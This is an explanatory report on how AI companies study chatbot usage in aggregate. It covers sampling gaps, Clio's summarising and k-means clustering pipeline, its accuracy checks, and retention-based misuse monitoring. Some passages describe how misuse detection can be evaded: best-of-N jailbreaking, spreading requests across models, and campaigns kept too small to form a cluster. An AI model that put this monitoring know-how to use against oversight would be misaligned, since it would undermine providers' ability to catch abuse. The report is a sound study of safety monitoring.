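# How AI companies analyse model usage in aggregate, and what it can show about risk

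## Why providers study usage in aggregate

A provider is a company that runs a general-purpose AI model and serves it to users, directly through a chatbot or through other firms' products. Examples are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each holds records of a very large number of conversations and has published figures about what people do in them. Providers usually study these records through aggregate analysis, in which software sorts and counts many conversations, and analysts see descriptions of groups and their sizes but not the conversations themselves. Google Trends is similar in that it shows how often people search for a topic without showing who searched.

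Aggregate usage figures matter for safety because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Before release, a provider tests its model, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that such tests cover only the problems that someone thought to look for. (Clio is Anthropic's system for aggregate analysis, since renamed Anthropic Insights.) Records of real use may reveal the rest. A provider could also survey people about what they do with AI, but Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) note in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* that surveys suffer from small samples, faulty memory and, increasingly, AI chatbots answering in place of people.

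### What the records contain

A record consists mainly of what the user typed and what the model replied, in order, along with details about the user and the session. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, gives an idea of the minimum. It includes the time of each exchange, the user's state and country, the technical headers that a browser sends with every request, and a scrambled version of the user's network address, which lets a researcher link two visits without learning the address.

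A provider with registered accounts knows more about its users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a public set of statistics on ChatGPT, breaks usage down by subscription plan, country, self-reported age and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. OpenAI does not collect gender, so it uses the name as a proxy. Records may also include uploaded files. Gemini users upload photographs of themselves and their families, which Tucker-Ray and colleagues rank among the most sensitive data a person can share.

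Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs, so it has no record of those conversations to study. The records that providers do keep cover only what happens within the product. A record may contain a letter that the model drafted, but not whether the user sent it or what the recipient did next.

### Four obstacles

Providers could in principle have studied these records from the start. Tamkin and colleagues name four things that stood in the way.

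The most obvious reason providers study usage in aggregate is that people tell chatbots private things about themselves and their employers. Anthropic ran an automated privacy check on 5,000 raw Claude conversations and found that roughly 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

Human review also has a cost for the reviewers. The work is repetitive, and some of what they read is distressing.

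Competition also gives providers a reason to keep usage data private, even when publishing it would serve the public, because rivals can learn from it who a company's customers are and what they want. Anthropic published its list of the most common uses of Claude but acknowledged that doing so could hurt it commercially.

The last obstacle is the number of messages. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote of millions a day. A year later, ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 2.5 billion a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Someone who read one message every ten seconds for eight hours a day would finish 2,880, so reading them all would take nearly 870,000 people. The number of users has kept growing, and CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported the company's new figure in July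 2026.

Having a model read the conversations deals with their scale and spares staff most of the reading. It is also cheap, with Tamkin and colleagues estimating a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. Whether it solves the privacy problem depends on how much private detail remains in the descriptions that analysts see, and researchers disagree about that. It does almost nothing about commercial secrecy, since the provider still decides which totals to release. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data on real-world use, and that their published analyses often address the company's questions instead of those an outside researcher would ask.

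### A pattern that no single conversation shows

Privacy and cost are reasons to avoid reading conversations one by one. An invented example shows another reason to look at them together.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short letter to the town council opposing a new bus lane, in the voice of a retired shopkeeper. A reviewer who read the whole conversation would rightly see nothing wrong with it. Now suppose that 3,000 accounts, all opened in the same fortnight, each ask for one such letter. The letters are written as if by different people, such as a nurse, a student and a father of twins, but they all make the same four arguments in the same order. Somebody is manufacturing public opinion, and a reviewer can only detect it by comparing the conversations.

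In September 2024, for example, Anthropic staff using Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic investigated, found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam network, and removed them.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The nurse's and the student's letters about the bus lane would have similar embeddings, although they share few exact phrases. A *cluster* is a group of conversations whose summaries have similar embeddings. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, such as "Write residents' letters opposing a bus lane", and nobody has to think of the category beforehand. A *classifier* is a program, or a model with written instructions,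 that assigns each conversation to a category fixed in advance, such as "fake letters to officials" (yes or no).

*Prevalence* is the share of conversations, or of users, that show a given behaviour, and the two shares can differ widely. If the provider handled 10 million conversations from 2 million accounts that month, the letters make up 0.03% of conversations but involve 0.15% of accounts. Readers need to know which share a published percentage refers to in order to interpret it.

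Classifiers miss some true cases and wrongly flag some non-cases. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. With a sensitivity of 90%, it would find 2,700 of the 3,000 letters. Even with a specificity of 99%, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 of the other conversations.

*Population-level risk* is harm measured across everyone affected by a model's use, beyond any one conversation or product. In the example, those people include the councillors and the town's bus passengers, who may never have used a chatbot. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers who write one must say what each piece of evidence supports, which is a demanding standard for a usage statistic to meet.

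### Research use and enforcement use

The spam network raises an obvious question. If analysts see only anonymous groups, how did Anthropic find the accounts and close them?

The company uses the same system in two ways. One is research into how people in general use the model, where analysts see only groups. The other is enforcement, which aims to find those who break the rules, so results can lead back to accounts. The table shows the differences as Tamkin and colleagues described them in 2024.

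| | Research use | Enforcement use |
|---|---|---|
| What staff see | Titles, descriptions and sizes of groups | The same, with links to accounts; designated reviewers can read flagged conversations |
| Groups with very few accounts | Dropped | Kept |
| Automated removal of groups with private details | Yes | No |
| Conversations covered | Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai | Also part of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude |
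| Who has access | Analysts, for the aggregate results | A small number of authorised staff |

Anthropic uses different safeguards for research and enforcement because the two have different purposes. For research, it applies an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and accounts that a cluster must contain before anyone may see it. The threshold protects the privacy of a person with an unusual problem, but it would also hide a fraudster working from one account, so enforcement runs don't use it. In enforcement, Anthropic does not penalise accounts automatically because of a cluster alone, and a person investigates first. Some of this work later appears in public threat reports, which describe misuse operations that a provider found and shut down.

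Companies' assurances that staff don't read users' conversations can cause confusion because they usually apply only to research. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that nobody, including employees, sees the underlying conversations when using the system for research. A reviewer on another team could still read a flagged conversation. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* notes that its researchers did not read users' messages, but this describes a single study and doesn't cover what the company's enforcement staff may read.

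Research on aggregate usage can also inform enforcement. When a research run at Anthropic finds a group of conversations that break the rules, the company's standard practice is to pass the aggregated result to its Safeguards team, which handles enforcement. This result describes the group without naming anyone, but the team can use it to decide where to look.

### From public datasets to outside access

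The first large collections of conversations came from researchers who ran public chatbot sites. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, holds a million conversations with 25 models, from up to 210,000 network addresses, but little information about the users, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). WildChat followed in May 2024 with another million. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to collect the transcripts.

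Anyone can read the conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and check a claim about them against the text, which is still a considerable advantage. But the people who took part may not be typical of AI users. Anthropic's researchers ran Clio on both datasets and found many requests in WildChat to write instructions for an image generator, and many attempts in LMSYS-Chat-1M to test what the models would refuse. On Claude.ai, by contrast, the largest category was building web and mobile applications, at over 10% of conversations.

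Anthropic published that finding in December 2024 in the paper that introduced Clio. The analysis of everyday use drew on a million conversations from one week in October.

Researchers at Google objected that Clio's privacy protection depends partly on a model following instructions to leave out personal details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a design with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output.

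OpenAI published its first large usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. The researchers estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by that July, and used automated classifiers to sort a sample of conversations by topic and purpose. The study covered only consumer plans. In February 2026 the company began publishing this kind of analysis regularly as Signals, arguing that governments, schools and employers were making decisions about AI based on anecdotes.

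Until August 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on whatever analyses the providers chose to do. That month, Anthropic announced that three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), had designed their own studies of Claude usage. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only descriptions of groups of conversations, with counts. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outside researchers of an AI company's own usage data. In November, Tucker-Ray and colleagues at Google applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, without looking at any images or individual prompts.

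### What a total can prove about harm

Most of these publications describe ordinary activity, such as coding, writing and looking things up. A rough total is often good enough for this. If the reported share of coding conversations is 10% and the true share is 12%, the error makes little difference.

Aggregate usage figures do not show how much harm occurred. If the provider in the bus-lane example announced that fake letters to officials made up 0.03% of last month's conversations, the council could have received 3,000 letters or none. If the organisers moved to a rival chatbot halfway through, the provider's figure would fall while the campaign carried on. A low figure might also mean only that the classifier missed letters in other languages.

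Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic accept that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent, and that it is unsuited to finding rare events, including a single case of extreme misuse. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic adds that clusters cannot support strong claims about how common different harms are, and recommends classifiers for that purpose. Yet a regulator, or an engineer writing a safety case, has few other sources that cover so many people. Both need to know what totals drawn from conversations that almost nobody has read can prove about harm to the people a model affects.

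## Which conversations are counted and which are missing

For an aggregate analysis, the provider chooses which products, plans and dates to sample conversations from, and any percentage it publishes applies only to those. For example, the finding that over 10% of Claude.ai conversations involved building web and mobile applications comes from conversations on two consumer plans during about a week of October 2024.

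### Drawing the sample

Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations for the Clio paper in two ways. For the figures on everyday use, they picked conversations at random, so length did not affect the chance of selection. For the comparison between languages, they picked individual model replies at random, then kept one copy of each conversation, up to the latest reply they had picked. Conversations with more replies were more likely to be selected this way, so long conversations make up a larger share of the second sample.

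Sampling conversations and sampling replies can give very different results. Suppose half of all conversations contain 2 replies and the other half contain 18. A random sample of conversations will be split about evenly between short and long, but a small random sample of replies will lead to long conversations about 90% of the time. If the long conversations were mainly about code, coding would look far more common in the second sample than in the first. Both methods are legitimate, but a reader can't compare percentages from the two.

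Analysts can also narrow the sample before counting. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used a small Claude model to select conversations related to US politics or voting, then ran Clio on only those conversations. Percentages from such a run are shares of political conversations, and the same behaviour would make up a much smaller share of all conversations.

The dates of a sample also affect which conversations are counted. Early editions of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people use Claude for, each used a seven-day sample. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day. It found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have greatly exaggerated how often people ask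 Claude about tax. A one-week sample could also overstate or miss misuse tied to an event such as an election.

### What the published studies covered

The first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used only conversations from the Free and Pro plans. That left out business customers, including those whose software sends requests to the model through an interface called the API. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added a million API transcripts to a million Claude.ai conversations.

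These transcripts came from first-party API traffic, which is requests sent directly to Anthropic rather than through a cloud company that resells its models. Anthropic said the sample covered a large fraction of that traffic. Later editions also include API traffic. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) used transcripts from November 2025, and PPC Land reports that the March edition sampled a million conversations from one week in February.

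| Study | Conversations in the sample | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, everyday use | 1,000,000 from Claude.ai Free and Pro | 17–24 October 2024 |
| Tamkin and colleagues, languages | 2,281,911 from Claude.ai Free and Pro | 24 October–13 November 2024 |
| Tamkin and colleagues, check on safety classifiers | 500,000 from Claude.ai Free and Pro | 31 October–13 November 2024 |
| Handa and colleagues, analysis of tasks | 1,000,000 from Claude.ai Free and Pro | December 2024–January 2025 |
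| Appel and colleagues | 1,000,000 from Claude.ai and 1,000,000 from the first-party API | 2025 |
| Economic Index, January 2026 | Claude.ai and first-party API | November 2025 |
| Economic Index, March 2026 | 1,000,000 from Claude.ai and the first-party API | 5–12 February 2026 |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Daily samples from chat, Cowork (an agent for office tasks), Claude Code (an agent for programming) and the first-party API | Spring 2026 |
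| Anthropic, pilot with outside researchers | About 250,000 for each of three groups, from Free, Pro and Max | April–May 2026 |

In the pilot, the Stanford and Oxford groups studied Claude.ai and METR studied Claude Code. METR's sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Programmers who work on confidential code may be less likely to agree, so the sample may contain too little of their work. Anthropic chose dates on either side of a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after.

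Other companies' studies have similar limits. OpenAI's first large study of ChatGPT covered only consumer plans, and Google's study of Gemini covered only conversations about making and editing images. Unlike the Economic Index, these studies give little information about how businesses use AI.

Some conversations also disappear from the results after sampling. Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic redacted or removed some clusters before handing over the rest. These accounted for 3% to 4.3% of conversations, depending on the group. Anthropic passed on most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards, so the released data is more useful for studying what people attempted than how they succeeded.

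### Conversations outside the sample

A provider may store a conversation but choose not to count it. Anthropic keeps chats from its standard Enterprise plan, for instance, but Tamkin and colleagues left Team, Enterprise and API customers out of the Clio paper because they wanted to study use by individuals. Anthropic does run Clio on some API traffic when it investigates misuse, but the paper contains none of those results. The public therefore knows less about business use than the company does.

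Zero data retention creates a deeper gap because the provider doesn't keep the text. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under zero-retention agreements, so it can count how often they flagged something. But it can't go back to last month's conversations to answer a new question, or reread a flagged one to check whether the classifier was right.

API data has a different gap, because it leaves out the product built around the model. If a company sells schools a homework app that uses Claude to write the answers, Anthropic receives the pupils' questions and any instructions the company adds. It doesn't see the app's warnings, or whether a teacher checks an answer before a pupil reads it. It also may not know how many pupils there are, since all their questions can arrive through the company's one account. Anthropic could then calculate what share of requests show some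 behaviour, but not what share of pupils. The amount of harm also depends on the product. A wrong drug dose is much more dangerous in an app for patients than in a tool that sends every draft to a pharmacist.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. The Economic Index leaves out this usage because it counts only API requests that reach Anthropic directly. If a bank moved its software from Anthropic's API to Amazon's, its requests would disappear from the statistics even if it used the model in the same way.

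No provider can sample its competitors' traffic. Tamkin and colleagues caution that patterns on Claude.ai may not hold for other systems, which may have quite different abilities and users. Open-weight models are even harder to study, because anyone can download the files and run the model on their own computer, and those conversations may not be recorded anywhere else.

One person's conversations can fall into all of these gaps in a single day. An accountant might use her own Pro plan to ask Claude about a knee injury before work. At the office, she might draft a client letter using her firm's Enterprise plan, then use bookkeeping software that sends requests to Claude through Amazon. She might ask ChatGPT for a recipe on the way home and talk through her debts with an open-weight model on her laptop in the evening.

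Only the question about her knee could have entered the 2026 pilot. Anthropic might also have the client letter, and OpenAI the recipe, but each company would think she rarely uses AI. A study of how heavily people rely on chatbots would therefore underestimate her reliance. The conversation about debt, perhaps the most important of the five for her welfare, would not appear in anyone's figures. People can also split up their activity on purpose, and Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio could miss misuse spread over requests to different models.

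Public datasets such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M don't fill these gaps, because their users weren't typical either. Tamkin and colleagues found that one of WildChat's top-level categories consisted mostly of prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They also found a large cluster in LMSYS-Chat-1M titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content", probably in part because visitors were testing the models' limits.

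Coding was common in both datasets and on Claude.ai, at between 15% and 25% of conversations. The datasets may therefore be a reasonable guide to some ordinary uses but a poor guide to abuse. They are more useful for testing methods. Before using any Claude user's data in the 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran each group's questions on WildChat so that the researchers could see what kind of output they would get and revise their questions.

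### The 30-day rule and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic tried to close the zero-retention gap for its strongest models with a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required users of Claude Mythos 5, and of Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to accept storage of their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but it affected organisations with zero-retention agreements.

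The company's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. Each version may look odd but harmless on its own. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the older safeguards for zero-retention customers screened each request separately.

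Under the 30-day rule, automated systems could compare requests over time. Anthropic employees could read a conversation only if the systems had flagged it for potential serious harm, or if the customer asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers read these conversations, using tools that prevented copying and logged every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Data from customers who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stayed in the cloud environment they already used.

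Many businesses objected to the data retention requirement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that they generally accepted that storing data had value for safety, but that those in regulated industries found the requirement difficult. A law firm or drug company may be under strict rules about who can see privileged documents or drug-safety reports, so it wanted its own cleared staff to review anything suspicious. Letting another company hold sensitive data also meant notifying customers and rewriting contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic as then backing away from the requirement.

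On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative for businesses called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In either case, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide whether to act against an account. They can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it, perhaps to appeal against a decision.

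The one exception is flagged images, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The system is for business and API customers. It does not change the data settings of consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta in November. A customer can store its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems then examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. When they find something, they send an alert to the customer, whose own staff investigate. The alert contains no prompts or responses,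 according to Pogorelec, and neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud company's can read the stored conversations. (Anthropic calls each alert a Safety Case, a product name unrelated to the safety cases that engineers write.)

When Amazon and Google sell Claude through Bedrock or a Google-managed service, they run the monitoring themselves, and the data never leave their environments. Customers pay for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm must also find people to handle the alerts.

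EFS may well catch attacks that the older screening missed, but it adds little to what is known about business use in aggregate. Only automated safety monitoring has access to the conversations, so Anthropic's researchers can't run a usage study on them. Counting alerts wouldn't give a reliable rate of misuse either. A customer's security team can identify false alarms only among its own alerts, and OpenAI, which receives alerts from many customers, can't check them against the conversations unless those customers cooperate.

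### How far the missing part can move a rate

Suppose a study covers 60% of all AI conversations, samples a million of them, and finds some harmful behaviour in 0.1% of the sample, or about 1,000 cases. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 60 in either direction. A bigger sample would reduce this error, but not the uncertainty about the 40% of conversations that the study could not reach.

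Simple arithmetic shows how much those conversations could matter. Let *s* be the share of conversations that the study covers, *r* the rate of the behaviour among them, and *u* the unknown rate among the rest. Then:

overall rate = *s*·*r* + (1 − *s*)·*u*

If nothing is known about the missing conversations, *u* could be anything from 0 to 1. If none of them show the behaviour, the overall rate is *s*·*r*. If all of them do, it is *s*·*r* + (1 − *s*). With *s* = 60% and *r* = 0.1%, the overall rate is between 0.06% and 40.06%.

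The upper figure is implausible for most kinds of harm, but ruling it out requires an assumption. One option is to assume that the unseen rate is at most *k* times the seen rate, which lowers the upper bound to *s*·*r* + (1 − *s*)·*k*·*r*. If *k* is 5, the unseen rate is at most 0.5%, and the overall rate lies between 0.06% and 0.26%.

With this assumption, the overall rate can't exceed *k* times *r*, however little of the traffic the study covers. Even if *s* were only 10%, the upper bound would be 0.46%. This limit is useful because nobody knows how many conversations take place on privately run models, so *s* isn't known exactly. But the result depends heavily on whether 5 is a fair value for *k*.

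A provider could find evidence about some of the missing traffic. Anthropic keeps classifier results for zero-retention customers, so it could compare how often the same classifier flags their requests and those of consumers. Similar flag rates would support a low *k* if the classifier works about as well on both kinds of traffic. It might not, because the two groups use the model differently. Anthropic found in 2025 that coding and office administration made up a larger share of API use than of Claude.ai use. A provider could also ask a few business customers to let it measure the rate in their traffic, but customers with less to hide might be more likely to agree.

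This kind of evidence doesn't exist for open-weight models run on private computers. There is good reason to expect more misuse there, because people whom a provider has refused or banned can switch to a model that no company monitors. A provider that got better at stopping misuse might therefore raise the rate of misuse on these models while its own figures improved.

It therefore makes sense to give different parts of the missing traffic different values of *k*. Suppose three-quarters of the missing 40% is business use with the same rate as the study found, and the rest is use of private models with a rate 50 times as high. The overall rate would be 0.59%, more than twice the earlier upper bound. Private models would account for 0.5 percentage points of that while handling a tenth of all conversations.

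Someone who can't defend any particular value of *k* can start from an overall rate that would matter and work out the unseen rate needed to reach it. If a regulator would act once the overall rate reached 1%, the unseen rate would have to be 2.35%, or 23.5 times what the study found. For most kinds of misuse, a rate that high would be surprising among a bank's staff, but not among people who moved to a private model because a provider banned them.

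## How conversations become labelled groups

After sampling conversations, a provider has to put each one into a form it can count. Clio uses a model to summarise every conversation, then groups similar summaries, names the groups and arranges the names in a hierarchy.

Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat that shows what happens at each step. A user pasted in a quiz question asking which of several things "was NOT an issue that the Colonists had with England (1 Point)".

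### Asking a question about every conversation

A *facet* is a question that Clio answers about every conversation. A simple program can answer some of these questions, such as how many turns the conversation had. For others, Clio prompts Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, with the transcript and a question like "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"

The instructions limit Haiku to two sentences and tell it to assume neither good nor bad faith, to be specific about anything harmful, and to leave out names and other proper nouns to protect privacy. Clio supplies the opening words of each summary ("The user's overall request for the assistant is to"), so they all have the same form.

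Haiku summarised the quiz question as a request to "answer multiple-choice questions about historical events" involving the colonies and England. That is nearly right, although the user asked only one question and "England" is a proper noun. More importantly, the summary omits the text "(1 Point)", which suggests that the user was taking a graded test. The later steps use only the summary, so they can't recover this detail.

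A facet asking whether the user was doing graded work might have kept it. The question therefore decides what the groups will be about, and small differences in wording can matter. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), which describes the pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, reports that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the results.

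If the answer to a facet is a number or a choice from a list, Clio tallies it. Only open-ended answers, like the summary of the quiz question, go on to the next step.

### Grouping similar summaries

Clio converts each summary into an embedding with a freely available model called all-mpnet-base-v2. The embedding is a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates for the summary. The quiz summary should be close to one about a quiz on the French Revolution and far from one about repairing a dishwasher.

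An algorithm called *k-means* then divides the points into *k* clusters, where *k* is a number that the analyst chooses. It starts with *k* provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

*J* = Σⱼ Σ₍ₓ in Cⱼ₎ ‖*x* − *μ*ⱼ‖²

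Here *C*ⱼ is cluster number *j*, *x* is the embedding of a summary in that cluster, and *μ*ⱼ is the cluster's centre. The formula squares the distance from each summary's embedding to the centre of its cluster and adds up the results. The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest possible total, and different starting centres can lead to different clusters.

Suppose each embedding were a single number, and six summaries had the values 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12. With one cluster, the centre is 6.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 125.5. With two clusters, the centres are 2 and 11, and the total drops to 4. A third cluster only reduces it to 2.5, and with six clusters it is zero because every summary is its own centre.

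Adding clusters never raises the lowest possible total, so the formula can't determine the best value of *k*. A common rule is to stop at the "elbow", where extra clusters no longer reduce the total by much. In the example, the elbow is at two clusters.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a paper on improving AI agents, applied this rule to 98 outputs of an agent that decides who may have access to something. The rule produced one cluster of 58 outputs, one of 37, and three with a single output each. The analysis treated those last three as negligible, which would be risky when looking for rare misuse.

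Real conversations rarely form groups as clear as those in the six-number example. Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuum, in which a history quiz blends into a history essay and then into a debate about politics. They tried other clustering methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well for dividing this continuum into neighbourhoods. The boundaries still depend heavily on *k*.

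If 3,000 of a provider's 10 million conversations are fake letters from the invented bus-lane campaign, a random sample of a million will contain about 300 of them. With *k* at 10,000, the average cluster has 100 conversations, so the letters could easily fill a few clusters of their own. With *k* at 500, the average is 2,000, and the letters would probably end up in a broader cluster about writing to local officials.

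A very high *k* splits a common topic into many nearly identical clusters, and more clusters fall below the aggregation threshold. Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the dataset, and *k* can reach many thousands. The company keeps the exact values secret because they could help someone work out how large a coordinated campaign can be before it shows up as a cluster.

### Naming the clusters

To label a cluster, Clio gives a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre. Sonnet must write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fit the first set but not the second.

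The outside summaries stop Sonnet from choosing a name that would suit the neighbouring clusters equally well. If they included history essays, for example, "Help with history homework" would be too broad. Sonnet named the cluster that contains the quiz question "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics". The name is specific about the format, but it covers both pupils who want answers and teachers who want questions.

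A sample of 50 can also miss a small part of a large cluster. If 2% of the cluster's conversations concern something dangerous, there is a 36% chance that none of them will be in the sample. Even if one is, the name may not reflect it, because the instructions call for a name that fits most of the summaries. Anthropic also warns of the opposite error, which is that names tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations in a cluster.

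In research use, Clio then applies its privacy checks to the clusters and their descriptions before analysts see any of them.

### Building the hierarchy

A list of thousands of clusters is hard to understand, so Clio sorts them into broader categories. Because the clusters' names and descriptions may not all fit into Claude's input at once, Clio embeds them and uses k-means again to divide the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40.

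Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, taking into account a few clusters just outside it. It then merges duplicates from different neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to suit the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats the process until only a few categories remain at the top.

The number of categories shrinks by about the same factor at each level. With *L* levels in all, the factor is:

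(number at the top ÷ number at the bottom)^(1/(*L* − 1))

With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels, this ratio is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1, so the middle level would have about 100 categories.

The quiz question's cluster went into "Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects", and from there into "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development". A reader who saw only the top level would have no reason to think of quizzes. Other top-level categories are even vaguer. For example, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" contains both a question about metaphysics and one about training a language model with less computing power.

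All the conversations in a cluster move through the hierarchy together. If Claude had put the quiz cluster under politics, every conversation in it would have counted as politics. An error at this stage can therefore change a published percentage much more than misplacing one conversation would.

Analysts explore the finished hierarchy as a tree or a map. They can also colour the clusters by another facet, such as language, to see which topics are unusually common in conversations in Japanese.

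### What a run costs

Processing 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices. The first step, in which Haiku reads and summarises the conversations, accounts for $45.00 of that. Naming 1,000 clusters costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs six cents.

The estimate assumes that the average conversation is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, usually a little less than a word) and that Haiku answers one question about each. A second open-ended question would nearly double the cost if Haiku had to reread every conversation. Length affects the cost even more. At the same prices, just reading 100,000 records of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500.

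### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues checked the steps separately by hand, then tested most of the pipeline on invented conversations with known topics.

| What they checked | Amount of material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 conversations | 96% accurate |
| Placement in clusters | 5,904 placements in 183 clusters | About 3% did not clearly belong |
| Names of higher-level categories | 1,094 placements in 183 categories | 97% of names accurate |
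| Recovery of known topics, ordinary conversations | 19,476 invented conversations | 94% correct |
| Recovery of known topics, concerning conversations | 19,488 invented conversations | 84% correct |

Half of the 200 conversations were a random sample from Claude.ai, and the other half had triggered Anthropic's safety tools. Reviewers accepted 93% of the summaries in the random half and 98% in the flagged half. Both figures are fairly rough because the samples are small. The true rate for the random half could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

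Most of the errors involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. If a request was harmful, Haiku usually included it. This helps find misuse, but makes the ordinary parts of such conversations more likely to go uncounted.

The misplaced conversations were often in a closely related cluster. For example, a request to analyse a stock was in a cluster about business case studies. The cluster names were accurate for 99% of random conversations and 96% of flagged ones. The inaccurate names for flagged conversations were usually too vague about the type of harm.

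Errors at different steps can add up. If 93% of summaries and 97% of placements are right, and the errors are unrelated, about 90% of conversations are handled correctly at both steps. Manual checks of single steps can't show whether the errors are related, which is a good reason to test the steps together as well.

For that test, the researchers first listed broad topics, 20 ordinary and 18 concerning. A version of Claude that tries to help with any request then suggested narrower topics within each. Claude wrote opening messages on those narrower topics in 15 languages, varying their length and tone, and continued each conversation as if replying to a real user.

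Clio summarised and clustered the results without access to the topics. The researchers then gave it the list of broad topics and had it assign each cluster to one. For the ordinary conversations, random guessing would have been right 5% of the time. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

Clio had the correct list of topics for the last step, so the 94% doesn't measure how well it invents categories. When the researchers let it build the whole hierarchy by itself, most categories were sensible but some were odd. For example, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

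Testing Clio on invented conversations may make it look better than it is. Claude wrote each conversation to fit a single topic, but Anthropic estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations cover several, and Clio puts each of these in only one cluster. Models from the same family wrote and read the test conversations, so the test may not have included phrases that Clio would misinterpret in real messages. Each topic also had nearly 1,000 conversations, so the test shows little about topics that make up one conversation in 10,000.

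The 84% for concerning topics may be too low for other reasons. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude was evasive when writing some of these conversations, so they may not have fit their intended topic well. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. A conversation claiming that doctors are hiding a miracle cure could reasonably go under either topic, but the test would count one of those choices as a mistake.

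All of these figures are about topics. The 2024 paper did not test clusters that describe how Claude behaved or how a user felt, so the figures provide no support for them.

### Sorting into fixed categories

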